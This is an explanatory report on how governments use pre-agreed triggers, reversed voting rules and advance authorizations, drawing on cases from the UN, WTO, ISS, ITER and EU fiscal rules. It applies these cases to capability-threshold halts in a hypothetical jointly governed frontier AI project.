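# Pre-agreed triggers and advance authorizations in place of real-time decisions between governments

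## What is a pre-agreed trigger?

A pre-agreed trigger is a condition that governments set in advance, along with a consequence that follows if the condition is met. Governments that run something together usually make decisions by sending representatives to a meeting, where they negotiate until they agree or vote. With a trigger, they negotiate early, so the consequence can follow without a new negotiation. Such triggers exist in the UN Charter, trade law, budget rules and sanctions regimes. The case for using them on advanced AI starts from the difference in speed between AI and negotiations between governments.

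OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as its most intelligent model to date, on September 3, 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on November 17. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI puts the new model 5.2 points above the old one on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Users switch to new models about as quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) cites figures from the hosting company Vercel that give AI models a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old.

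A council is the body of government representatives that decides for an international organization or project. One example is the council of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. ITER's *Governance week* (2026) gives June and November as the council's usual meeting months, and ITER's *Project performing to schedule and cost* (2025) describes two-day sessions at which the delegations review the previous six months. The first session of 2026 ended on June 26. If the next one fell around November 20, as in the previous two years, GPT-6 Astra was both released and superseded between the two sessions.

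Governments can also meet without reaching a decision. In June 2024 the ITER council received a proposal for a new baseline, the master plan for the project. Five months later, according to ITER's *Support for baseline approach* (2024), the council endorsed the "overall baseline approach" and let the builders use the proposal as a working plan. In June 2025 the council was still reviewing it (ITER, 2025). By June 2026 ITER (2026) was describing the project's work as execution "under Baseline 2024."

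The episode is evidence of how long a large ordinary decision takes, but we can't infer from it how fast the same governments could move if something frightened them. A baseline shapes years of work and spending, and nobody needed an answer within days. The council can also hold an extraordinary session if a member or the Director-General asks for one.

The work continued while the council deliberated, and this matters more than the delay. Continuing is sensible on a building site. In an AI project, though, whether to continue may be the very thing the members disagree about, and in that case a council that has not yet decided has in effect decided to continue. A trigger changes what happens before the council reaches a decision.

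### How councils vote

Voting rules cause part of the slowness. The ITER Agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), contains most of the rules a reader needs to know.

The most demanding rule is unanimity, which requires every member to agree. The agreement lists the council's powers under 26 letters, and twelve of them require unanimity, including appointing the Director-General, setting the total budget and admitting new members. The last entry, which also requires unanimity, includes a catch-all for any other powers the council may need. So the council probably needs unanimity to respond to events the drafters did not foresee.

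A unanimity rule gives each member a veto, the power to block a decision alone. A treaty can also give one member a veto on one subject. At ITER, for example, decisions about public health, safety, licensing and environmental protection need the agreement of the host, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community).

Consensus is a little softer. A decision passes by consensus when no member objects, so a government can let through something it dislikes without having to vote for it. A determined objector can still block. ITER's members must try for consensus on most of their remaining business, and if they fail they vote, with weights that reflect what each member contributes. (Europe pays almost half the cost of construction, and the other six split the rest equally.)

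A qualified majority is a share of the vote, larger than a bare majority and often two-thirds, that the rules set in advance. For example, an amendment to the UN Charter needs the approval of two-thirds of the 193-member General Assembly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. That is 129 states.

A joint AI project is a proposal for several states to own and govern a frontier AI laboratory, meaning one that trains the most capable models. It would presumably have a council, and its founders would bargain over these same rules. The states whose membership matters most would have the most reason to hold out for a veto.

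### The five parts

Any pre-agreed trigger has five parts, though drafters do not always write all of them down:

- The condition is the fact or event that matters.
- The finding is the act of declaring that the condition has come true.
- The decision rule settles whose agreement, if anyone's, must come between the finding and the consequence.
- The consequence is what then happens.
- The restart rule settles who may end the consequence, and on what evidence.

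Drafters can decide separately whether each part is automatic or left to somebody's judgment. Article 19 of the UN Charter is one of the simplest of these arrangements, and it contains both kinds. Under the text printed in China Daily, a member has no vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the preceding two full years. The Assembly may still let the member vote if it accepts that circumstances outside the member's control kept it from paying.

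The condition here is arithmetic, although members negotiate the dues it depends on. As Onmanorama (2026) explains, the Assembly sets a scale of dues every three years, from 22 percent of the budget for the largest payer down to 0.001 percent for the poorest countries, using a formula that includes the size of each economy, its external debt and its income per person. Once the scale is set, Article 19 requires only a comparison of two sums. If the drafters had instead written "persistently fails to pay a fair share", somebody would have had to judge persistence and fairness every time.

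It is easy to tell whether an arithmetical condition has been met. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues* describes a letter in which Secretary-General António Guterres named five members that were losing their vote: Lebanon, South Sudan, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea and Gabon. He had almost nothing to weigh. A UN spokesperson explaining the rule told reporters that "it's not a decision of the Secretary-General." The exemption does require judgment, because the accounts don't show whether a government could not pay or preferred not to. The Assembly makes that judgment, and it granted the exemption to three African countries that were also in arrears.

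A debtor is suspended automatically unless there is a vote to exempt it. If the drafters had required a vote to suspend, every suspension would have depended on how many allies the debtor had.

The consequence is fixed, whereas a looser text might have provided for "appropriate measures" and left the members to decide later what those were. It is also narrow. Gabon was on the Security Council when it lost its Assembly vote, and it kept voting in the Council.

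A member can regain its vote in two ways. It can pay enough to fall below the two-year line, which requires no one's permission, or it can obtain a special decision of the Assembly, which requires the agreement of many other members.

The rule does operate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January 2026 that Venezuela, which owed $38 million, had no vote in the Assembly for this reason. The United States, the largest debtor, paid $725 million toward the regular budget in September 2026. RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026) quotes a UN spokesman as saying that the country still owed $1.312 billion but no longer risked losing its vote in 2027. The American share of the 2026 regular budget is 22 percent of $3.45 billion, or about $759 million. Counting that budget alone, the remaining debt is about 1.7 years of dues.

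This is some evidence that an automatic consequence can influence even a very powerful member, although Washington may have had other reasons to pay. It is better evidence of a weakness, since a member that knows the exact threshold can pay just enough to avoid the consequence, and the UN is still short $1.312 billion.

### Three families

Pre-agreed arrangements differ most in their decision rule, and it helps to keep three families apart.

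Article 19 is a trigger with an automatic consequence. When its condition is met, an official says so, and the consequence follows without a vote.

A reversed default is a rule under which a measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. The World Trade Organization handles rulings in trade disputes this way. When a panel of trade specialists finds that a country has broken the rules, the members adopt its report unless all of them, including the country that won the case, agree to reject it. The European Union's reverse qualified majority is a milder version, under which a proposal stands unless a qualified majority votes it down. The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran applied the same idea to nuclear safeguards. Members may still vote under a reversed default, but only to stop a measure, so a government that opposes one has to find allies, whereas under ordinary rules it need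 only withhold its consent.

An advance authorization is permission given beforehand to a named person or body to act if stated circumstances arise. NATO's supreme commander holds some such permissions. A civilian example is the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia run with other partners and which sometimes has to move to avoid debris.

| Family | Case | Condition | Who makes the finding | What a vote can do |
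|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic consequence | Loss of a UN Assembly vote | Arrears of two years' dues | The Secretary-General, from the accounts | Spare a member that could not pay |
| Reversed default | Rulings in WTO disputes | A country has broken trade rules | A panel of trade specialists | Reject the ruling, if every member agrees |
| Advance authorization | Moving the space station | Collision risk above 1 in 10,000 | NASA, from US military tracking data | Nothing; no vote takes place |

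The space station's operators arrived at the present arrangement in stages. According to a NASA presentation by the flight dynamics specialist Lark Howorth, the agency began trial collision warnings with Russia in 1996, when Americans were living on the Russian station Mir. The condition for a warning was that an object was predicted to enter an imaginary box around Mir. The only consequence of finding such an object was that NASA notified Moscow. Nobody expected the Russians to move the station, and they never did.

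For the new station, the planners replaced the box with a calculated probability of collision and set actions for two levels of risk. Above 1 in 100,000, the controllers maneuver if it is convenient. Above 1 in 10,000, they always maneuver if possible; otherwise the crew shelters in the Soyuz, the capsule that can take them home. The planners chose the numbers to balance safety against disruption of the station's work. They also wrote "validity criteria" for the incoming tracking data, so that a bad measurement would not trigger a maneuver.

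According to NASA (2009), the US Department of Defense screens for close approaches and supplies the predicted miss distance and its uncertainty. NASA then computes the probability of a collision, analyzes the risk and decides whether to maneuver. This process led to five avoidance maneuvers across all of NASA's spacecraft in 2008.

A rule of "always maneuver" comes close to being an automatic consequence, but SatNews' *NASA's Orbital Debris News…Dodging Deadly Debris = Duck + Cover (Report)* (2014) describes an exception in the flight rules, under which the station does not move if moving would put it or its crew at even greater risk. Someone has to compare those risks while the debris is approaching. The partners have agreed in advance who makes that comparison and what number triggers it, but not its result, which would be hard to settle beforehand.

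The arrangement has outlasted much political trouble between its two main partners. NASA's *Space Station Raises Orbit Avoiding Orbital Debris* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the docked Russian cargo ship Progress 89 fired its thrusters for 5 minutes and 31 seconds to raise the station clear of a fragment of an old American weather satellite. NASA coordinated this "Pre-determined Debris Avoidance Maneuver" with the Russian space agency Roscosmos and the other partners. The case was easy in one respect, because no partner gains from a collision and a short burn requires little of them. A government that believes it is ahead in AI, or only slightly behind, may not see a halt the same way.

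ITER's Director-General is responsible for safety and may take all measures necessary to manage the organization, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. These general powers resemble a pre-agreed trigger but are looser, because the articles that grant them set no numerical threshold and name no event at which the Director-General must act.

Suppose the members of a joint AI project want a training run to stop when a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers a stated response. They have to specify the level, who tests the model and declares the result, and whether the council must approve the stop, may only cancel it, or has no role. They also have to define what stops and for how long. Finally, they have to give someone the power to restart the run, based on evidence that the members will accept even when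 they want different outcomes. Which of these five parts will still require a decision at the time, however carefully governments draft the agreement?

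## When is it better to decide in advance?

A government that decides in advance can act as soon as the event occurs, but it acts on a judgment it made months or years earlier, when it knew less. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied this tradeoff since the 1950s, mostly in central banks, courts and trade treaties, and much of what they found also applies to triggers.

### Rules and discretion

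Policymakers have discretion when they are free to choose whatever looks best at the time. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even well-informed and well-meaning policymakers may not get the best results this way.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the best thing the government can do is build dams and levees to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. Each of the government's choices is the best available at the time, but the outcome is worse than if everyone had believed in a rule against flood protection.

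Inflation works the same way in their model. Unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expect, so policymakers with discretion have a reason to raise inflation unexpectedly. People come to expect the higher inflation, and the country ends up with more inflation and as much unemployment as before. Economists call this the time consistency problem, and it was part of the work that won Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so a council whose members agreed about everything could face it too.

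In a joint AI project, expensive training runs are like the houses on the flood plain. Suppose the laboratory's managers expect the council to decide what to do only after a model crosses a capability threshold. By then the members will have paid for the chips and will want the results, so the managers can reasonably expect the council to let the run finish, and they will plan runs that pass the threshold. If they believe the council will stick to a pre-agreed trigger, they will plan differently, so the trigger can be useful even if it never fires.

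Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also wanted rules to be slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for instance by having them take effect two years after Congress passes them. That exception is a problem for triggers, which are meant for emergencies, because it would let governments rewrite a trigger just when it starts to constrain them.

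A rule also has to be believable. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied how people make commitments believable. In one example, a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He can make an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller knows about the bet, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent is in the same position if his board has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

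Schelling also saw that the seller can undo such a commitment by finding the person on the other side of the bet and paying him a little to cancel it. If everyone concerned can join the negotiation, the commitment has no effect. The governments bound by a trigger usually sit on the council that could repeal it, so they can release one another whenever they meet. Slowness helps in this one respect, because a council that meets twice a year and needs unanimity to repeal a trigger will struggle to do so in the week after it fires.

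Commitments can also cause deadlock, since two parties may bind themselves to incompatible positions. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who can declare beforehand that they will reject any offer below some level. When agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough negotiators. Negotiating a halt during an emergency would invite this tactic, because any council member could announce that its parliament would never accept a halt without compensation. Members can do the same while negotiating a trigger in advance, but a deadlock would harm them less then.

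### Rules and standards

Lawyers use "rule" in a narrower sense. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to find out in advance which speeds are safe. Standards take more work to use, because drivers and judges have to work out the answer each time. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

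This comparison does not especially favor triggers, because drivers meet speed limits every day, whereas a joint AI project might cross a given capability threshold only once. The case for a trigger therefore has to rest mainly on avoiding delay. If the condition were as vague as "unacceptable risk", the members would lose much of the time they hoped to save by debating whether it had been met.

Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be crude or elaborate. A crude rule covers some harmless conduct and leaves out some harmful conduct. The equivalent errors for a trigger are false alarms, when it fires without the danger being present, and misses, when it fails to fire despite the danger. More detail may reduce both errors, but it also gives drafters more to negotiate and the people subject to the rule more to exploit.

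### Leaving a way out

No drafter foresees every case. Economists call an agreement that leaves some cases open an incomplete contract. Halac and Yared (2014) start from this problem in studying fiscal constitutions, the rules that limit government budgets. Such rules cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be worth having even though governments tend to overspend. Laurens, in *A springboard or a safeguard*, applies the idea to treaties and lists ways of adapting them, including periodic reviews, joint bodies and amendment procedures. Drafters of a trigger can fix the condition and the immediate consequence, but somebody will have to judge whatever they failed to foresee, most likely when the members are deciding whether to restart.

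Governments can prepare for the unforeseen with an escape clause, which lets a country suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked why almost all trade agreements have one. In their model, two governments agree to keep tariffs low, but neither knows how hard its own industries will press for protection in later years. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure cheats and the agreement may collapse. The clause lets that government raise tariffs for a while, accept a penalty and return to cooperation. The other side tolerates this because it may need the clause itself someday.

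The size of the penalty for using an escape clause matters most. If it is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, and if it is too large, they abandon the agreement when the pressure gets bad enough. A country that used the escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, had to negotiate compensation with the affected exporters or face equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that "rules with costly discretion" can be better than rules with no discretion.

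Escape clauses also make agreements easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner draw on the political scientist James Fearon's point that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. A trigger with no escape clause would therefore be very hard to negotiate.

The trade analogy is limited, because a country can remove a tariff after a year, but the harm from a dangerous AI system may be irreversible. For a joint AI project, it seems safer to stop the run first and then let a member request a check that would allow it to resume. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analyze a rule of roughly this kind. An agent, such as a division manager with a budget, acts freely up to a threshold and must submit to a fact-finding audit to go further. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best rule available. Beshkar and Bond (2017),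 in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe the same design in world trade law, where governments choose their tariffs freely below a cap and must verify their circumstances to exceed it. Halac and Yared's main model assumes that audits are always accurate, which is not true of tests of AI models.

States can also prepare for unforeseen events by giving an agreement an expiry date. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats limited duration as insurance, because it lets states sign an agreement without accepting its terms forever. She predicted that states would use it more when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when it is more burdensome. Her predictions held in a random sample of agreements. Rosendorff and Milner expected expiry dates and planned renegotiations to be more burdensome than escape clauses, and therefore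 less common.

It would be safer to keep an AI threshold in force until the council adopts a new one than to give it an expiry date. There is a good case for an expiry date, because a threshold negotiated for one generation of models may mean little two generations later, and GPT-6 Astra had a successor after 75 days. But if the members could not agree on a replacement in time, they would have no threshold.

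### An illustrative model

A small model can show when these considerations favor a trigger. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger is present | 0.1 |
| D | The council's delay, in days | 30 |
| h | Harm per day of delay, if the danger is present | 1 |
| H | Harm of a miss | 100 |
| C | Cost of a needless stop | 2 or 20 |
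| aT, aC | False-alarm rate of the trigger and of the council | 0.3, 0.05 |
| bT, bC | Miss rate of the trigger and of the council | 0.1, 0.05 |

The trigger acts at once but makes more mistakes. Its expected loss is pbTH for misses plus (1 − p)aTC for false alarms. The council has the same two kinds of loss at its own error rates. It also loses p(1 − bC)hD, because even when it recognizes the danger it takes D days to act. The trigger is better when

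p(1 − bC)hD > p(bT − bC)H + (1 − p)(aT − aC)C.

The left side is the harm from the council's delay. The right side is the harm from the trigger's extra mistakes, first the additional misses and then the additional false alarms. With the values in the table, the left side is 2.85. If the harm from a needless stop is 2, as it might be for a short hold (a stop that lapses or comes up for review after a fixed time), the right side is 0.95 and the trigger is better. If the harm from a needless stop is 20, the right side is 5.0 and the council is better.

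Members don't have to settle their disagreement about AI risk before they can agree on a short hold. In the same comparison, the trigger is better for a short hold whenever p is above about 2 percent, but for a long stop only if p is above about 17.5 percent. A government that puts the danger at 5 percent and another that puts it at 15 percent should therefore both accept an automatic short hold and want the council to decide on a long stop.

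The model so far overstates the benefit of a short hold because it assumes that the hold prevents all the harm. A hold only postpones a dangerous run unless somebody extends it. Suppose instead that the trigger imposes a 30-day hold, with a loss of 2, while the council decides whether to order a long stop, with a loss of 20. The council examines every case, whether or not the trigger fires, and its mistakes are independent of the trigger's. The expected loss is then about 2.2, compared with 4.25 if the council decides alone and 6.4 if the trigger alone imposes the long stop. Most of the gain comes from reducing the loss due to delay from 2.85 to about 0.29, while needless holds add only 0.54.

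The main argument for automatic short holds followed by review is that the trigger can act quickly while leaving the council to make the decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. This works only if the council finishes its review before the hold lapses. ITER's council took five months to reach even a partial decision on its new baseline, so the drafters would have to choose the length of the hold and the council's procedure together.

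The model leaves out several things that could reverse the result. Its error rates are fixed, but people who know the test can prepare for it, as a country behind on its UN dues can pay just enough to keep its vote. A developer that keeps its scores slightly below the threshold raises the miss rate without making anything safer.

It also covers only one occasion. With these numbers, three out of four firings are false alarms. Each does little harm, but after several, the members may begin to ignore the trigger or try to repeal it. In a military crisis, even one false alarm might start an escalation, so a small fixed C is unrealistic there.

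Finally, the model uses the same costs for every government. The government that expects to profit most from the run loses more from a halt than one that would like its rivals to slow down. Each may suspect the other of influencing the finding. The formula has no term for trust, and without trust a member may ignore a correct finding.

### Vague thresholds in the laboratory

The model takes it for granted that everyone knows where the threshold is. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that much depends on this.

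For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and put them into groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in emissions and the €15 loss for a climate catastrophe, although nobody told the students this. Each student finished with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any.

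Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, and neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game. When the students knew that the threshold was exactly 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought fewer than 100 chips. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets than those who knew it (166 chips on average, against 152) but bought about half as many (77, against 151).

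The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is about to reach it, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back a chip still saves €1 but raises the chance of losing €15 by only one percentage point, an expected loss of 15 cents.

Cooperation should therefore break down at a certain range of uncertainty. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated this range as 15.8 chips by dividing the €15 loss by the €0.95 that a student saves on an expensive chip after giving up its €0.05 return. They compared five versions of the game, with ten groups of ten students in each.

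| Threshold (chips) | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break falls between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so they may come from the same sessions and are probably not a second confirmation.

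A later experiment found a weaker effect of threshold uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Western Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 and would lose 90 percent of what they had left if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. When players knew the threshold was $120, the average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 percent. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, the chance was 42 percent, still much better than the near-total failure in Magdeburg.

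Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference to the chance, which was 38 percent. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, the increase could be luck. In those last ten groups, members could have been completely safe by paying $22 each, but most groups aimed for the middle of the range, at $20 each, and only two reached the safe total.

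Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. A vague threshold is therefore better than none, but people treat it as permission to go some way into the dangerous range.

A threshold in a treaty differs from the ones in these games because the members can know where it is without knowing at what level of ability an AI system becomes dangerous. They can also make the consequence of reaching it certain, even though the danger is not. Barrett and Dannenberg argue similarly that when the threat from climate change is too uncertain to deter anyone, governments have to create a threat of their own, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does by restricting trade with countries outside it. A trigger with a vague condition would bring back uncertainty about where the threshold is.

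It is hard to say how far any of this applies to governments. The players were mostly students who had equal stakes of a few dozen euros or dollars, did not know one another's names and could not punish a cheat. Governments have unequal stakes, long memories and many ways to retaliate, which could make cooperation easier or harder. Contributions in the games also add up, so one player's generosity can cover another's shortfall, whereas one laboratory that trains a dangerous model may do the damage however careful the others are. Even in Magdeburg, two of the ten groups that knew the exact threshold missed it because a single student in each bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged.

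## How do reversed voting rules make decisions nearly automatic?

Under a reversed voting rule, a measure takes effect unless its opponents collect enough votes to stop it. The World Trade Organization has used such a rule to settle trade disputes since 1995, and the rule routinely produced binding rulings for more than twenty years, until one member found a way around it. The European Union has used a milder version since 2011 to punish euro countries for excessive deficits, but it imposed no deficit fines in the rule's first decade.

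### Trade disputes before and after 1995

The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), also sent disputes to panels of specialists. But a panel's report was not binding until the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the country that had lost the case could block the report by objecting. For most of GATT's history, a country could also block the other side's request for a panel, or the winner's later request for permission to retaliate. Losing countries often let reports through anyway, but winners depended on their goodwill.

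Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets consensus as the general rule in the Dispute Settlement Body, a council of all the members. For four decisions, however, the Understanding reverses this rule, so the step goes ahead unless there is a consensus to stop it.

| Decision | Article | What the members do unless all of them agree not to |
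|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | 6.1 | Set it up, at the latest, at the second meeting that considers the request |
| Adopting a panel's report | 16.4 | Adopt it within 60 days, unless one side appeals |
| Adopting an appeal report | 17.14 | Adopt it within 30 days |
| Authorizing retaliation | 22.6 and 22.7 | Authorize it once the loser's time to comply has run out and an arbitrator has settled any dispute about the amount |

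Under negative consensus, members can reject a ruling only if all of them agree, including the country that has just won. They have never done so, so in practice the panelists decide the case and the governments' vote is a formality.

The drafters also made the finding hard to obstruct. Three panelists hear a case as individuals and take no instructions from governments. Citizens of the disputing countries may not serve unless both sides agree. If the two sides cannot agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them, so a country cannot avoid a ruling by rejecting every candidate.

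Two countries that both want more time can still get it. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on July 28, 2026, which put the 60-day deadline in late September. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), China and Türkiye asked the members in November to wait until December 17 while they kept talking, and the members agreed. The United States supported a similar delay in another case that spring. As the USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) records, it did so on the understanding that negative consensus would still apply if either side proposed the report later. (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative.)

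Negative consensus removes the loser's veto, but the procedure is still long. A complaining country normally spends 60 days in consultations before it can ask for a panel. From then until the adoption of the ruling, a case with an appeal should take no more than 12 months, and the loser may get another 15 months to comply. Even if everyone keeps to this schedule, retaliation comes almost two and a half years after the complaint.

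### The appeal judges

Because rulings were now almost certain to be adopted, the negotiators added an Appellate Body as a safeguard against bad ones. It has seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. Under Article 17.2, the members appoint the judges for four-year terms and must fill vacancies as they arise. But the negotiators did not reverse the vote on appointments or name anyone to choose the judges if the members could not agree. The ordinary rule in Article 2.4 therefore applies, and any member can block an appointment.

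The United States began to do this. The judges' terms started running out in June 2017, according to the timeline in *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI). By December 2019 only one judge was left, when three were needed to hear an appeal, and that judge's term ended a year later.

The loss of the judges also lets a losing country keep a panel report from being adopted, and so from taking effect, by appealing it. Under Article 16.4, the members may not consider a report for adoption until any appeal is complete, and no appeal can be completed without judges. Trade lawyers call this tactic appealing "into the void", and it gives the loser back the veto it had under GATT.

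Both rules applied at one meeting on November 24, 2026. Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its products, and the United States objected. That only delayed the panel, because the members must set it up at the next meeting that considers Brazil's request unless Brazil itself agrees to drop it. Then Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that they start selecting appeal judges. The WTO reports that the United States objected again, and this time its objection was enough to block the proposal. Brazil can therefore expect to get its panel, but if it wins, the United States can stall the ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges.

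The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations the members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The members could have corrected the judges. *Arrested Norm Development* points out that the treaty gives them the exclusive power to adopt interpretations of WTO law, and that they have never used it. So a government that objected to the judges' reading of the law could neither block their reports nor, in practice, get the other members to overrule them. Blocking appointments was one of the few things it could still do alone. This doesn't show that the American complaint is right, but it suggests that losing a veto over decisions makes governments care more about who makes them.

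Other governments have also appealed rulings to the non-functioning Appellate Body. By April 2025, WTO members, including the United States, had appealed 32 panel rulings this way, according to WTO figures in the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*. Indonesia did so in a dispute over raw materials, and the EU protested that it was "de facto blocking" a final result, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The EU had apparently lodged the same kind of appeal in another case. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its own tax credits while blocking appointments to the body for the 95th time.

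Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which governments promise in advance to send appeals to arbitrators. Article 25 of the dispute rules already allowed them to do this by agreement. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that arbitration is now mandatory between participants, while other appeals go unheard. The article examines two arbitrated appeals, over frozen fries in Colombia and medicines in Turkey, but treats the sample as too small for definite conclusions. The arrangement does not help a country whose opponent has refused to join.

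Governments still bring cases, starting 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). They presumably see some value in a panel's ruling even when the loser can keep it from becoming binding.

### France and Germany in 2003

When one euro country borrows too much, the others may have to rescue it or suffer if it defaults. EU governments therefore agreed in 1992 to keep annual deficits within 3 percent of GDP and public debt within 60 percent. Their Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out a procedure, ending in a fine, against governments that broke the limits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, watches national budgets and recommends each step, and the Council of finance ministers decides. Until 2011 the ministers had to approve sanctions by a qualified majority.

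Governments disagreed from the start about how automatic the sanctions should be. Sacher (2022) recounts in *Avoiding the Inappropriate* that when they negotiated the pact, Germany wanted automatic sanctions, France wanted ministers to keep control, and France largely prevailed. By 2003 both countries were over the deficit limit. That November the Commission asked the ministers to declare that the two governments had done too little and to put them on formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

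France and Germany gathered enough votes to block the recommendations, and the ministers suspended both procedures. The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that they may decline to adopt a recommendation but may not replace it with their own text. The ruling protected the Commission's role but did not revive the two cases. In 2005 the governments made the pact more flexible.

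Ministers also protected one another less openly, by editing the Commission's annual reviews of national budget plans before adopting them. In *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact*, Baerg and Hallerberg compared 224 drafts with the final texts, covering 15 countries from 1998 to 2013, and found that ministers had weakened 67 of the drafts, or 30 percent. France benefited most often, 11 times, and in general large countries and countries with euroskeptic publics got the most favorable changes. The editing made later enforcement harder, because ministers could hardly punish a government for a problem they had already removed from the record.

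### The 2011 rules

After the Greek debt crisis, EU lawmakers tried to take the ministers' protection away. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), a euro country can be made to pay in four steps:

1. The Council decides that the government has not taken effective action to correct its deficit.
2. The government has 10 days to send the Commission a reasoned request for a smaller fine or none.
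3. Within 20 days of the Council's decision, the Commission recommends a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP. It may also recommend reducing or cancelling the fine, either because of the government's request or because of exceptional economic circumstances.
4. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days. A qualified majority can also amend it.

The same reversed vote applies to two milder sanctions, both deposits of 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission can recommend an interest-bearing deposit when a government ignores a warning about its budget plans, and one without interest when its deficit becomes excessive. Only ministers from the other euro countries vote.

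Seng and Biesenbender (2012), in *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis*, calculated how much harder the reversed rule made it to block a sanction under the vote weights of the time. If Germany was accused, the other 16 euro countries would vote, with 184 votes between them. Under the ordinary rule, 48 votes were enough to block a sanction, and France and Italy alone had 58. Under the reversed rule, opponents needed 136 votes and 62 percent of the population, so even a coalition of the largest countries would have needed eight members. A coalition of the smallest countries would have needed 15 of the 16, up from 9 under the ordinary rule.

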